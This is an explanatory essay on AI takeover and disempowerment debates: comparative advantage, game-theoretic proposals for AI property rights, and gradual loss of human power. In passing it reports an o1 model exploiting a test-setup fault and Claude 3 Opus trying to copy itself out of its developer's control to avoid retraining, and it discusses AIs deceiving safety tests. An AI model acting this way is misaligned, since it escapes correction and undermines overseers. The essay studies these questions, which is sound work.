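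Even without any theft, wages can fall too low to live on. Sylvania can always refuse a bad deal because it has its own fields and kitchens, but a worker who owns nothing has no such fallback. Suppose a person can inspect one shipment an hour, and an AI can do the same inspection using a cent's worth of computing. No employer will pay the person more than a cent per inspection. Ten hours of work then bring in ten cents. If food costs $5 a day, the worker starves, even though they earn more than they would without the trade.

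The cent in this example is a market price, and it would be higher if computing were scarce. If the computing needed for one inspection could earn $50 doing something else, an employer would pay a person $40 to do the inspection. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* defends human work on these grounds. It argues that a radiologist should handle the cases that need a lot of context, because the computing needed for those cases could diagnose thousands of other scans. But the article concedes that comparative advantage does not explain how the two sides divide the gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI* similarly notes that the principle shows who should do which task to get the most output, but not whether the resulting wage is enough to live on.

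Economic models of the arrival of human-level AI have produced mixed results. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages stay high while labor is scarce compared with capital. Once automation passes a threshold, wages fall steeply until labor earns no more than capital does at the margin, even though some tasks still need humans. In one scenario in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), wages collapse in this way but later recover and grow again. In another, some tasks always remain for humans and wages keep rising. The paper warns, however, that comparative advantage does not prevent wages from falling. Horses had a comparative advantage over humans before the combustion engine and have one now, but the engine greatly reduced the value of their work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) still includes a role for people who check the work of AI agents or decide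 what the agents should aim for, but calls the human advantage in deciding aims "strictly provisional".

This shows that trade alone can't support the claim that humans would be safe, though not that wages will collapse. Hanson's retirees did not depend on trading their labor, since they lived on savings, but they did need those savings to be secure.

### Whether AIs would bother to take so little

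Yudkowsky's thread mainly argued against the hope that superintelligent AIs would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is large. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy if it left a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it, and Yudkowsky expected that an AI with no interest in humans would not give up the sunlight either.

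Yudkowsky's argument requires AIs that always have some use for more energy. As evidence, he pointed to a security test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the program that the model was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a second fault in the test setup, used it to start the program, and made the program output the answer. He argued that companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and that training an AI to solve them also trains it not to give up. An easygoing AI would earn less, he thought, so some company would build a more driven one, and even a lazy AI might build a hard-working successor to save itself effort. The o1 test is good evidence that an AI can persist at an assigned task, but it doesn't show that an AI would always want more energy.

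The small numbers also support the other side. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so 800 gigawatts would keep eight billion people alive, as Yudkowsky himself pointed out. A very slight wish to keep humans around would be enough for AIs to spare that much power. His argument therefore depends on AIs not caring about people at all, or caring about them in some way that doesn't involve leaving them alone.

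Fear of disorder could also be enough to stop AIs from taking what humans own. Suppose the AIs would lose a tenth of their income if property rights collapsed. Seizing the Earth's sunlight would then lose them more than it gained, on average, if it added even a 1 in 200 million chance of such a collapse. But this protection might come too late, because until AIs can build on a large scale in space, the Earth's land and energy are nearly everything there is to take, and humans own most of it.

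### Safe property in a future without human values

In the comments under *Two Visions of Heritage*, Yudkowsky wrote that one would naively expect a universe in which very few agents share your values to contain very little that you value. This objection would apply even if AIs took over slowly and respected all human property rights.

The argument does require that the things people value rarely come about by accident. Yudkowsky gave a reason for thinking so in another post published that day, where he predicted that any aliens humans met would have no sense of humor. He thought this was a safe prediction, like predicting that a lottery ticket will lose, because minds with a sense of humor are a tiny part of all the minds that could exist. People overestimate that part, he thought, because every mind they know has a sense of humor. If he is right, agents that do not care about humor, friendship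 or fairness will not fill the universe with those things.

A second assumption is about how value scales with resources. If humans kept a millionth of all resources and lived splendidly on it, someone who measures value by the resources that go to good ends would say that 99.9999% of what was possible had been lost. Someone who mainly wants people alive today and their descendants to live well might feel that almost everything important had survived. Better property law would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what is valuable.

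Hanson replied that values have always changed and that some changes, such as ems' milder view of death, did not seem terrible. But his examples are not very close to what worried Yudkowsky. Hunters, farmers and factory workers disagreed about a great deal but had much the same brains, and ems would start as copies of particular people. Yudkowsky was thinking of designs outside what he called the "tiny human dot" in the space of possible minds. Today's language models are somewhere in between. They aren't copies of anyone, but they aren't random draws from that space either, because developers train them on huge amounts of human writing. Yudkowsky's argument becomes weaker the more of human values these models learn and keep.

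It also creates an awkward trade-off for Hanson, because a smaller human share is safer but leaves more of the future to whatever the AIs happen to want.

### Why good intentions would not be enough

Yudkowsky's remedy was to give AIs the right goals, which he saw as much more a technical problem than a matter of persuading developers to be good. "Good intentions are not only common, they're cheap," he wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why*. He thought careful researchers stood out because they knew a single misstep could be fatal and could tell a strong assurance from a weak one.

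Yudkowsky wanted techniques that could guarantee in advance that each change an AI made to itself would preserve its goals, a standard closer to a mathematical proof than to a good test record. Suppose each change has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, which would be an excellent record by most engineering standards. Over a billion changes, the AI should still expect about a thousand corruptions, and the chance of avoiding all of them is practically zero. The guarantee would cover the internal rule by which the AI chose its actions, rather than the consequences of those actions in the outside world.

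Persuasion has since become more important to people who hold this position. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), an introduction whose writers include Yudkowsky and Soares, concludes that the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods is human extinction. It calls for an aggressive policy response, and in his thread on sunlight Yudkowsky mentions a treaty that would shut down superintelligence development everywhere. So people who think that goals decide the outcome now ask for a powerful institution, but one that would restrain human developers before superintelligence exists rather than govern AIs afterwards.

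Hanson did not object to Yudkowsky's technical work. In the comments under *Not Taking Over the World*, he compared the situation to a dozen people standing around a ring that would make its owner all-powerful. If they could not make a deal and someone was about to grab the ring, Hanson said he would grab for it too if he thought he would use it better. He approved of someone planning for that case even if it was unlikely. But he worried that people who overestimated its chances would neglect other important futures, much as he thought global warming, though real, drew too much attention from other problems. He also asked whether people could wait to think about the problem until it appeared.

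The complaint about attention is fair when applied to a local foom, but it has little bearing on Yudkowsky's other two arguments, which concern the futures with many AIs that Hanson wanted people to study. Waiting would make sense if the work could be done quickly or if there would be a long warning, but Yudkowsky expected the work to be extremely difficult.

Another objection is that good goals might not be enough. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco when rival AI booking systems make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs overbook in response, prices rise, and hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty, even though every system does its job. Real cases include pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices above the competitive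 level without communicating. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that designers should treat institutions as a basic part of AI systems. This supports Hanson's view that rules matter when many AIs interact. But the AIs in these cases still work for people, so the cases give no reason to think that rules would protect humans from AIs that wanted to be rid of them. Yudkowsky's 2008 plan avoided the booking problem by leaving one friendly AI with no rivals, a solution few people would accept today.

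## The case for giving AIs property and contract rights

Hanson expected AIs to keep the peace with humans if both lived under laws that AIs had reason to preserve. He said little about how AIs would gain legal rights, which they currently lack. Several writers have since developed his view into a proposal to let AIs own property and make contracts that courts enforce, so that an AI would have something to lose by revolting.

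The most detailed version of this case is *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. They ask what humans and AIs would each have reason to do under different laws. They consider AIs that can plan, anticipate human responses, and have goals at least partly different from their owners'. The AIs need not be conscious, but they must be moderately powerful, meaning too strong for humans to be sure of controlling them and not strong enough to win a war with little loss.

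### What the law says now

Under current law, an AI system is the property of whoever makes it. The owner may copy, change or delete it, and the courts and police will back the owner. The AI has no legal rights or duties. Anyone who makes a deal with it can refuse to pay, and if they pay, the owner can take the money. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib told the podcast host Daniel Filan that any coins in an AI's digital wallet would by default belong to the company that owned the AI. He also thought it was probably illegal for a bank to open an account in an AI's name.

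At least three US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, objects and parts of the natural environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah prohibited government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI. Contract, property and injury law in the United States is mostly state law, so these legislatures would have to change their statutes before courts there could treat an AI as an owner.

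A legal person does not have to be human. Corporations own property, sign contracts and sue in their own names almost everywhere, and Salib and Goldstein use them as a model for AI rights.

### Why each side would attack

Suppose a company finds that its AI's goals overlap with its own by only 40%. A replacement with an 80% overlap would be worth much more, so the company will want to shut the AI down or retrain it. Either would stop the AI from getting what it wants, which gives it a reason to resist. If it resists, the authorities will side with the company, so the AI also has a reason to disable anyone who might help the company. A loser who survives can strike back, so each side does best to attack decisively.

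Salib and Goldstein represent this with the following payoffs. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma. AIs do better by attacking, whatever humans do. They get 1,000 instead of nothing if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans leave them alone. The same is true of humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size. Threats of punishment do not help, because an AI that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to lose.

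Salib and Goldstein assume the order of the payoffs. They acknowledge that other games might fit, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Some evidence suggests that AIs resist retraining. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya 2026), which calls for a "Synthetic Social Contract" with AIs, cites an experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. When the model had information about retraining that conflicted with its values, it tried to copy itself out of the company's control 35–80% of the time in one setting. Without that information, it did so 0.5% of the time. This supports the premise that an AI may resist its owner, but the experiment did not test whether a promise of legal rights would have changed the model's behavior.

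### Why a right not to be harmed would not be enough

People who want rights for AIs often have in mind protections like animal cruelty laws. An AI might have a right not to be deleted, or not to be retrained without its consent. With only these rights, its owner could still make it work all day on the owner's projects.

In the model, such a right moves some of the humans' gain to the AIs. When humans exploit AIs that obey, the AIs now get 1,500 instead of nothing, and the humans get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The AIs prefer this to war, which would bring them 1,000, and the humans prefer it to leaving the AIs alone, which would bring them 3,000. The result is peace, but humans are safe only as long as they keep exploiting the AIs, because if they left the AIs alone, the AIs could gain 5,000 by attacking.

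This peace also depends on the exact numbers. Let V be the gain from a one-sided attack and t the amount that the right transfers to the AIs. The AIs obey only if t > 1,000, and the humans keep to their side only if V − t > 3,000. Both conditions can hold only if V exceeds 4,000. Salib and Goldstein give the example of V = 3,999, where the two sides still face a prisoner's dilemma that no right of this kind can resolve.

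AIs would also have little reason to believe the promise. Humans would have to give up something for every benefit AIs got from such a right, so they would always be tempted to take it back. They would be even more tempted if they expected AIs to grow stronger, because crushing the AIs now would look easier than making concessions later.

### How small trades change the game

Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary commerce between humans and AIs because a contract not to destroy each other could not be enforced. If one side broke it, there would be no court left to hear the case. In an ordinary trade, an AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use however it liked. If either side cheated, the courts would still be there to make it pay damages.

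A sale is itself a small prisoner's dilemma. The buyer does best by taking the goods without paying, and the seller by taking the money without delivering. In the model, an honest trade is worth 3 to each side and cheating is worth 5. Once the victim can sue, cheating is worth only 2, so both sides keep their word. The right to make contracts would be useless to an AI whose owner could seize what it earned, so AIs would need property rights too. They would also need the right to sue people who damaged them or used threats to get better terms.

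A side can attack only once, for 5,000 points if it succeeds, but it can keep earning three points per trade for as long as the peace lasts. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001 points. Unlike a right against deletion, a trade leaves both sides better off, so humans have their own reason to keep the arrangement going.

The calculation leaves out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but that is true only if the discounting is mild. If each trade is worth a fraction d of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − d), which is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. Parties who traded every day could therefore discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer trade, while those who traded once a year could discount it by less than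 0.06%.

The model also works only if trade has no known end. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would have a reason to attack just before it. Expecting this, each would have a reason to attack earlier still, and so on back to the beginning. An AI that could foresee when humans would have nothing left to sell would be in roughly this position.

Even when trade is worth more than attacking, a side that expects an attack does better to attack. If an AI thinks humans are as likely to attack as to trade, attacking is worth 3,000 on average, so peaceful trade has to be worth more than 6,000 to be the better choice. That takes over 2,000 trades instead of 1,667. Each side's expectations of the other therefore matter a lot, and Salib and Goldstein think the law can improve them. Humans who granted AIs rights while still able to dominate them would be giving up something valuable,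 which would be good evidence that they meant to cooperate.

Salib and Goldstein also cite studies of trade and peace among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies had similar abilities and could expect to remain useful to each other, which is in doubt with AIs.

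### When humans have little to offer

Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme would fail if AIs no longer gained anything from trading with humans. AIs would at first trade for land, machines and other resources, but once they had bought those, humans would have only their labor left to sell. Comparative advantage might preserve some demand for that labor, depending on what the AIs were short of. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it may pay people to look after its servers, because people do not need advanced chips to live. If it is short of energy, it does better to seize the power supply and let people starve, because they use energy it needs.

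Proponents of these rights hope that a very capable AI would get past an energy shortage, perhaps by helping to build fusion reactors, and would then be short of chips again. That might happen, but an AI that learned to make chips cheaply would soon be short of energy, so there is no reason to expect chips to remain the scarce resource, as humans would want.

War also destroys resources, which gives both sides a reason to settle even without trade. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would be better off with any division that gave each of them more than that. But the terms get worse for humans as AIs get stronger. If AIs had a 95% chance of winning the same war, they could expect 76% from it and humans 4%, so humans could hope to keep between 4% and 24% in a settlement. If the AIs could win without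 destroying anything, there would be no surplus to bargain over.

### Property as a focal point

Guive Assadi makes a different argument, which he thinks would hold even if human labor were worthless. He treats secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that parties settle on because each expects the others to. His example is Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in total wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win a war if Alaska resisted. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody else would feel their own property was safe afterwards.

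AIs that robbed humans would face the same problem, because each would have to wonder whether it would be robbed next. Even an AI that nobody robbed would find less to buy, because others would stop working and investing. This argument requires AIs to have property of their own, which is why Assadi wants to grant it to them, but it doesn't require them to like humans, fear them or trade with them. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could earn wages to buy them, and it would have to weigh that income against the risks of a revolution.

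In the earlier calculation for Hanson's retirees, humans were protected because robbing them risked a general breakdown of property rights. If AIs own property, they would lose more in such a breakdown. But their owning property does not by itself make robbing humans more likely to cause one, since AIs might all switch to a new rule that left humans out and protected everyone else. Assadi considers three such rules.

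Assadi agrees that his argument would fail if only a single superintelligence had property rights. An AI that could defeat everyone else alone would have nobody to fear and no need of an economy. This scenario would require a very fast takeoff, though, and he puts the chance of AI software improving itself explosively at 5–10%.

Another objection is that property belongs only to those with superhuman skill at coordinating. Yudkowsky expects AIs to have this skill and to use it against humans. Assadi replies that even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree, because they hide their strengths from each other and cannot bind their future selves. He thinks reading each other's code would help less than people suppose, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. AIs might jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one of them could hide a back door in it. He adds that large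 gaps in sophistication do not usually lead to theft. His example is Amazon, which is far better organized than a man selling ice cream on a beach but leaves him alone. The example is weaker than it looks, because the ice cream seller, like any other citizen, is protected by courts and police much stronger than Amazon.

The last rule is that property belongs to AIs simply because they are AIs. Assadi points out that most divisions of the world into two groups do not lead to war, and that AIs who worked in mixed organizations might side with their human colleagues against other mixed groups. He thinks the surest way to make "AIs against humans" the obvious division is to deny rights to all AIs. This is a good point, but it also counts against part of Salib and Goldstein's plan, which would deny AIs any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. Those limits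 may well be wise, but they would leave AIs as a separate legal class with a shared grievance.

### Taxpayers and pensioners

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offers a more political version in the first post of a series called *Classical Liberal AGI*. He assumes that AIs will outcompete humans economically, and argues that everything humans have will then depend on whether today's laws, contracts and property rights survive. Shares are worth nothing if nobody honors them, and a government can pay its citizens an income out of taxes on AIs only if the AIs pay their taxes.

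Patel compares the AIs to American workers and humans to pensioners. He says that someone with a six-figure salary gives roughly 20% of it to old people. Hardly any of these workers would choose to give money to a millionaire retiree in Illinois, but they pay because it is easier than becoming an outlaw or leaving a country where their business is doing well. If the tax were 99%, or the law barred them from working, many would leave. Patel wants governments to avoid putting AIs in that position, and to respect the AIs' autonomy, their wellbeing and the contracts people make with them.

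He thinks humans start in a strong bargaining position, because they own the computers, the factories and the capital, and can do physical work that the first capable AIs will still find hard. AIs that built their own civilization in the desert would grow more slowly than AIs that leased car factories and bought electricity from humans. Humans may have this advantage at the start, but it shrinks with every factory that AIs build or buy.

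The comparison also leaves out some reasons why pensions last. Workers can expect to benefit from pensions when they grow old, but AIs will never become human. Pensioners also vote, and one reader objected that a state might stop serving people once it no longer needed them. In a separate comment under the post, a reader suggested that AIs could escape the tax without going into exile, by challenging it in court and working to change the system legally. Patel's argument gives AIs a reason to stay within the legal system, but they could still use votes, lawsuits or lobbying to take away the humans' share.

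### Who pays for training

If an AI keeps its wages, its maker is left to pay for its training. Assadi sees this as an advantage, because a company could recover its costs only from AIs that chose to hand over part of their wages, and only aligned AIs would choose to. Companies would therefore have a strong commercial reason to solve alignment. Salib and Goldstein instead assume in their model that the AIs are misaligned, and ask how to live with that. Patel also looks for incentives that would work even if AIs felt no affection for humans. He writes that if Peru wanted a deal with China, it would not try to make every future Chinese leader fall in love with it.

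In his interview with Filan, Salib suggested solving the cost problem with a debt. An AI might owe its maker perhaps 15 or 20% of its revenue until the investors had earned a large return, such as a hundred times their investment. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, which makes an economic case for the same set of rights, also suggests giving AI companies a share of what their AIs earn. Patel's post discusses taxes on AIs but not training costs.

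These proposals can conflict. If the law made AIs pay, a company could collect even from an AI that despised it, so Assadi's incentive would be much weaker. If payment were voluntary, companies would have a reason to train AIs to be generous to their makers, but such generosity is only a small part of wanting what people want. Salib also acknowledged that if rights made AIs unprofitable, companies might avoid building AIs that qualified for them, or move to another country.

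### Wealth, numbers and second thoughts

The most obvious objection is that property makes its owners powerful. AIs that could earn and save might soon own most of the economy, and if they could also copy themselves, they would outnumber humans many times over. Governments might grant such rights for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dan Hendrycks's warning that AIs might take on human traits to appeal to people's compassion, which could lead governments to give them a right not to be "killed" or deactivated.

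Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that under their proposal an AI might trade peacefully, use its earnings to become far more powerful, and attack once it was sure to win. They reply that in their model AIs without rights attack anyway, so at worst, granting rights delays the war. But they also say that a delay could be very harmful, because humans would have had some chance against the AI earlier but none once it had grown stronger.

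Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to spend money on weapons or political influence. It could also require them to report what they use their computing power for. AIs with property would have something to lose by disobeying, so the authorities could fit the penalty to the offense. Salib and Goldstein would base penalties on how much a violation helped the AI become ungovernable, since the violation might not yet have hurt anyone. They also suggest that humans prepare a way to cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, a step that would hurt AIs more than people.

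All of this depends on humans being able to notice and punish violations. That will be hardest with powerful AIs, which are the most dangerous and the main reason for having the duties.

Another objection is that rights might be impossible to take back. Salib and Goldstein call this the best argument they can think of against granting rights too early. They expect that if AIs tried to overthrow humans and failed, people would quickly unite to withdraw the rights. That seems plausible, but such a united response is less plausible if AIs grow rich over thirty years without breaking any laws.

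Another problem is that AIs have little reason to trust rights that humans can easily take back, and the peace depends on that trust. But if humans can't take the rights back, a mistake in granting them is permanent. Assadi's argument suggests that taking them back would be hard, because confiscating the AIs' property would alarm every other owner, including humans.

The Windfall Trust post answers worries about wealth more optimistically. It argues that AIs who kept some of what they earned would work harder and invent more, much as Russia's economy grew after the abolition of serfdom. Governments could then tax the richest AIs and redistribute the money. In the post's example, AIs consume half of all resources, so humans come out ahead only once the economy is more than twice as large as it would have been without AI rights. If those rights raised growth from 8% to 10% a year, humans would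 be worse off for the first 38 years. The comparison with serfs is also uncertain, because serfs wanted things for themselves and their families, while an AI's effort may depend much more on its training than on its pay.

### Copies

Before a court can enforce an AI's property rights, it has to know which AI owns the property. A company can run the same model in millions of conversations at once. Filan asked Salib whether the owner would be the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the weights together with the software around them, or each separate conversation. Salib did not think there was a natural answer. He would draw the line wherever it made the system run most efficiently, considering whether the copies had similar goals and could communicate with each other. The law already lets a corporation hold property even though the people in it want different things.

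If every copy of an AI is a separate owner, a copy that owes money could pass its savings to a new copy and leave its creditors with nothing. But if all the copies share one account, a court that fines one of them takes money from millions of others that did nothing wrong.

Salib and Goldstein think the first highly capable AI may amount to a single decision-maker, however many copies of it are running, if the copies share the same goals and can coordinate. That would fit their two-player model but seriously weaken Assadi's argument, which depends on there being many AIs with different goals. Copies with the same goals would have no reason to fear that one of them would be next.

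### Training that changes the owner

Developers train an AI by adjusting its weights in a very large number of small steps. During training, it might become capable enough to qualify for rights, and the next step might change what it wants. Such a change is one of the main things the AI would want protection from. Filan pointed out that if the AI could refuse further training, its abilities would stop growing through training at that point. Salib had not considered this, and said that such a limit might be a good thing.

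Developers could also release the AI as it is and keep training a copy. The released AI would keep its goals, but it might still object because the improved copy would compete with it for the same work and chips, and would be a much closer rival than any human.

Safety testing raises a similar problem. Developers want to test an AI before they release it, and to retrain it if it fails. Salib said that an AI facing such a test would have much the same reasons to deceive or resist its makers as one that a company owned outright. He was willing to base an AI's duties after release, such as how much it had to report, on its test results. He was less sure what to do with an AI that enjoyed human suffering. Hardly anyone would want to release it, but a company that kept the power to retrain it would also keep the threat that the proposal tries to remove.

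## The view that institutions stop protecting people who are no longer needed

Supporters of property and contract rights for AIs want AIs to have a reason to keep the legal system going. Other writers think the system might keep going and still stop serving humans. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes most fully how this could happen without any AI revolt, theft or sudden jump in abilities. Kulveit and colleagues agree with Hanson that institutions matter a great deal, but they think institutions have treated people fairly well mainly because economies, states and cultures could not work without people.

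### Why institutions have served people

People influence institutions on purpose when they vote, go on strike or boycott a company. They also influence institutions just by being needed. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed has mattered more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need people.

Someone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, truck drivers and baristas, mostly working for their own benefit, produce what people with money want. Most people have money because they can do useful work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy. If AIs did the work, money would stop flowing mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

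States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. It also had to be careful how it treated the families of its soldiers and police, because soldiers and police could refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. A government that taxed AI companies, policed its streets with machines and let AIs draft its laws would have fewer reasons to listen to its people. Elections might continue, but the government would risk less by ignoring the voters.

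Oil states give some idea of what happens when a government depends less on its people. Where a government relies on oil revenue and hardly taxes its citizens, the citizens tend to take less part in politics, and the government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. But oil wealth doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. However, Norwegians still staff their own state and army, so even Norway doesn't show what would happen if a government didn't need its people at all.

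Culture has also depended on people, because ideas needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AIs can now spread ideas too. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody, manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the stories became training data for other companies' models, some of which now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

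### How one replacement leads to the next

Each step makes sense to whoever takes it. A company that has a person check every decision loses business to one that doesn't. Employers must follow minimum-wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions for human workers, but they face few equivalent costs for AI systems. Students avoid training for work they expect AI to take over, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people and more reason to buy AI. Governments fear falling behind their rivals.

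One remedy is to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make people depend on the state just when the state had stopped depending on them. A government funded by its citizens' taxes loses money if they do badly. If AI companies funded it instead, it would lose that reason to protect its citizens, and it could threaten to stop their payments. People without wages would still be better off with the payments, but they would need some way to keep control of the government that pays them.

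Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot afford food or housing even though the economy looks prosperous. Hanson thinks a tiny share of a very rich world would be plenty, so he could accept relative disempowerment. For anyone who shares his values, the important question is whether it would turn into absolute disempowerment.

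*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes a similar loss of bargaining power after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do. Its author expects labor-replacing AI to entrench those who already hold power, who would at first be human.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted technological progress. People who are losing jobs and influence might slow AI down while they still have votes. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated this resistance and argued that companies made rich by AI would spend heavily on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. But many governments eventually restricted smoking, so lobbying can delay regulation without preventing it.

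### What owning shares would require

If humans own the companies that own the AIs, they could live on dividends. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that this ownership would not keep them in charge. Its main example is Europe's landed aristocrats, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution but became minor players within one or two centuries.

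One difficulty is owning the right assets. The aristocrats had farmland, but the highest returns came from factories and railways. Diversifying through an ordinary index fund does not fully solve this, because the fund buys large listed companies, while much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new firms that outsiders cannot invest in. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel report that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

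Even if humans went on owning nearly all the capital, most people could own almost none of the capital that mattered. The richest 1% of American households hold 54% of the public stock that households own, the next 9% hold another 39%, and the poorer half hold 1%. About half of that last group's wealth is real estate, usually a home, which adds nothing to the production of robots.

Owners also rarely capture all the value their capital helps to create. Suppose 1% goes to newcomers in each round of growth. After 69 rounds, the original owners have half their original share of the total. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* guesses that existing owners keep less than half of the new value. If they kept half, ten rounds would leave them with about 0.1% of their original share. This calculation treats the newcomers as AIs, but AIs cannot own anything under current law, so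 the share the owners lost would go to other people, such as founders and managers. Humans as a whole would start losing ownership only if the law changed, as advocates of AI property rights propose, or if AIs found ways to control companies that legally belonged to humans.

Owners also have to judge the advice AIs give them. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, Kulveit compares people dealing with far more capable AIs to a five-year-old dealing with her parents. Her parents can usually change what she wants without forcing her, often by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. If an AI adviser recommended giving up voting rights in return for higher dividends, a shareholder might agree, perhaps rightly, but couldn't tell whether the advice was good.

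In what seems the best reply, a commenter on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argued that if alignment works well and takes few resources, the owners' AIs will be as capable as anyone else's and completely loyal. Similarly, if the aristocrats had entered the Industrial Revolution with a matching share of the industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them, they would probably have kept their position. So the problem of advice is largely the alignment problem that worried Yudkowsky, though in a setting with many AIs and no takeover.

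Loyal advisers would not determine who makes the rules. Kulveit notes that a property right is often just a row in a database run by a state or company, and holds only while the state is willing and able to enforce it. Shareholders therefore need lasting influence over taxes, company law and the courts. Commenting on Patel's proposal for bringing AIs into the legal system, Kulveit wrote that groups that lose all their economic power seem rarely, if ever, to keep their political power.

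### Losing nearly everything legally

A calculation shows how much humans could lose lawfully. Suppose humans own all wealth today and total wealth grows by 30% a year for 30 years, to about 2,620 times its present size. In some cases, humans also pay a yearly levy on their wealth and get none of it back.

| What happens to human wealth each year | Human wealth after 30 years, compared with today | Human share of all wealth |
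|---|---|---|
| Grows 30%, no levy | 2,620 times | 100% |
| Grows 30%, then pays a 2% levy | 1,429 times | 55% |
| Grows 30%, then pays a 5% levy | 562 times | 21% |
| Grows 5%, no levy | 4.3 times | 0.16% |
| Grows 5%, then pays a 2% levy | 2.4 times | 0.09% |

Slow growth reduces humans' share far more than the levy does here, and wealth can grow slowly even when it is invested well. Owners who earned a 30% return and spent 25 points of it would also see their wealth grow by only 5%, so humans could lose nearly all of their share simply by living well on dividends.

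People whose wealth had grown 4.3 times could be richer or poorer in practice, depending on what they needed to buy. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive about 5% of the world's income. If that share and the supply of resources both stayed the same, the rent on land and other resources would rise as fast as the economy, by a factor of 2,620. These people could then rent about one six-hundredth as much land as before. Manufactured goods and entertainment might cost almost nothing while housing became unaffordable, so relative disempowerment could become absolute. Better technology might prevent this by growing food on much less land or by bringing in resources from space.

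Owning land would protect people from high rents but not from taxes on land. Economists tend to like land taxes because a tax cannot make land disappear or move abroad. Suppose a robotics firm would pay $100,000 a year for the plot under a family's house, and the law taxes all land at 80% of its rental value. The family would owe $80,000 a year to stay, the same amount the firm would owe if it owned the plot. A legislature could pass such a tax for the sake of efficiency, without wishing to harm anyone.

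In these examples, nobody takes human property by force. AIs could respect every human property right and still end up owning almost everything. Expropriation is a separate danger.

### Pensioners and large companies

Institutions already protect many people whose labor no one needs, such as pensioners who live on taxes and savings and wealthy heirs who live on dividends. Institutions have also adapted to large changes. Patel points out that American lawmakers in the 1780s never imagined companies with supply chains employing millions, yet the US government still governs Apple.

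*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper that proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, responds to the fear of gradual disempowerment. It argues that the returns from automation will go to somebody, and that governments can redistribute them, especially to people who lose their jobs. It also argues that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

Redistribution would be affordable. In an economy 2,620 times as large as today's, a 0.1% tax on output would raise more than twice what the world now produces. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, but adds that once people without capital have no leverage, supporting them is charity.

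The appeal to voting assumes that elections will keep their influence, which is part of what is in dispute. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue but argue that they will decide less. The pensioner example is also incomplete, because workers hope for pensions of their own and many have retired parents, as do many of the officials and police who keep the system running. No society has yet tried to support an entire population that its economy, army and civil service could do without.

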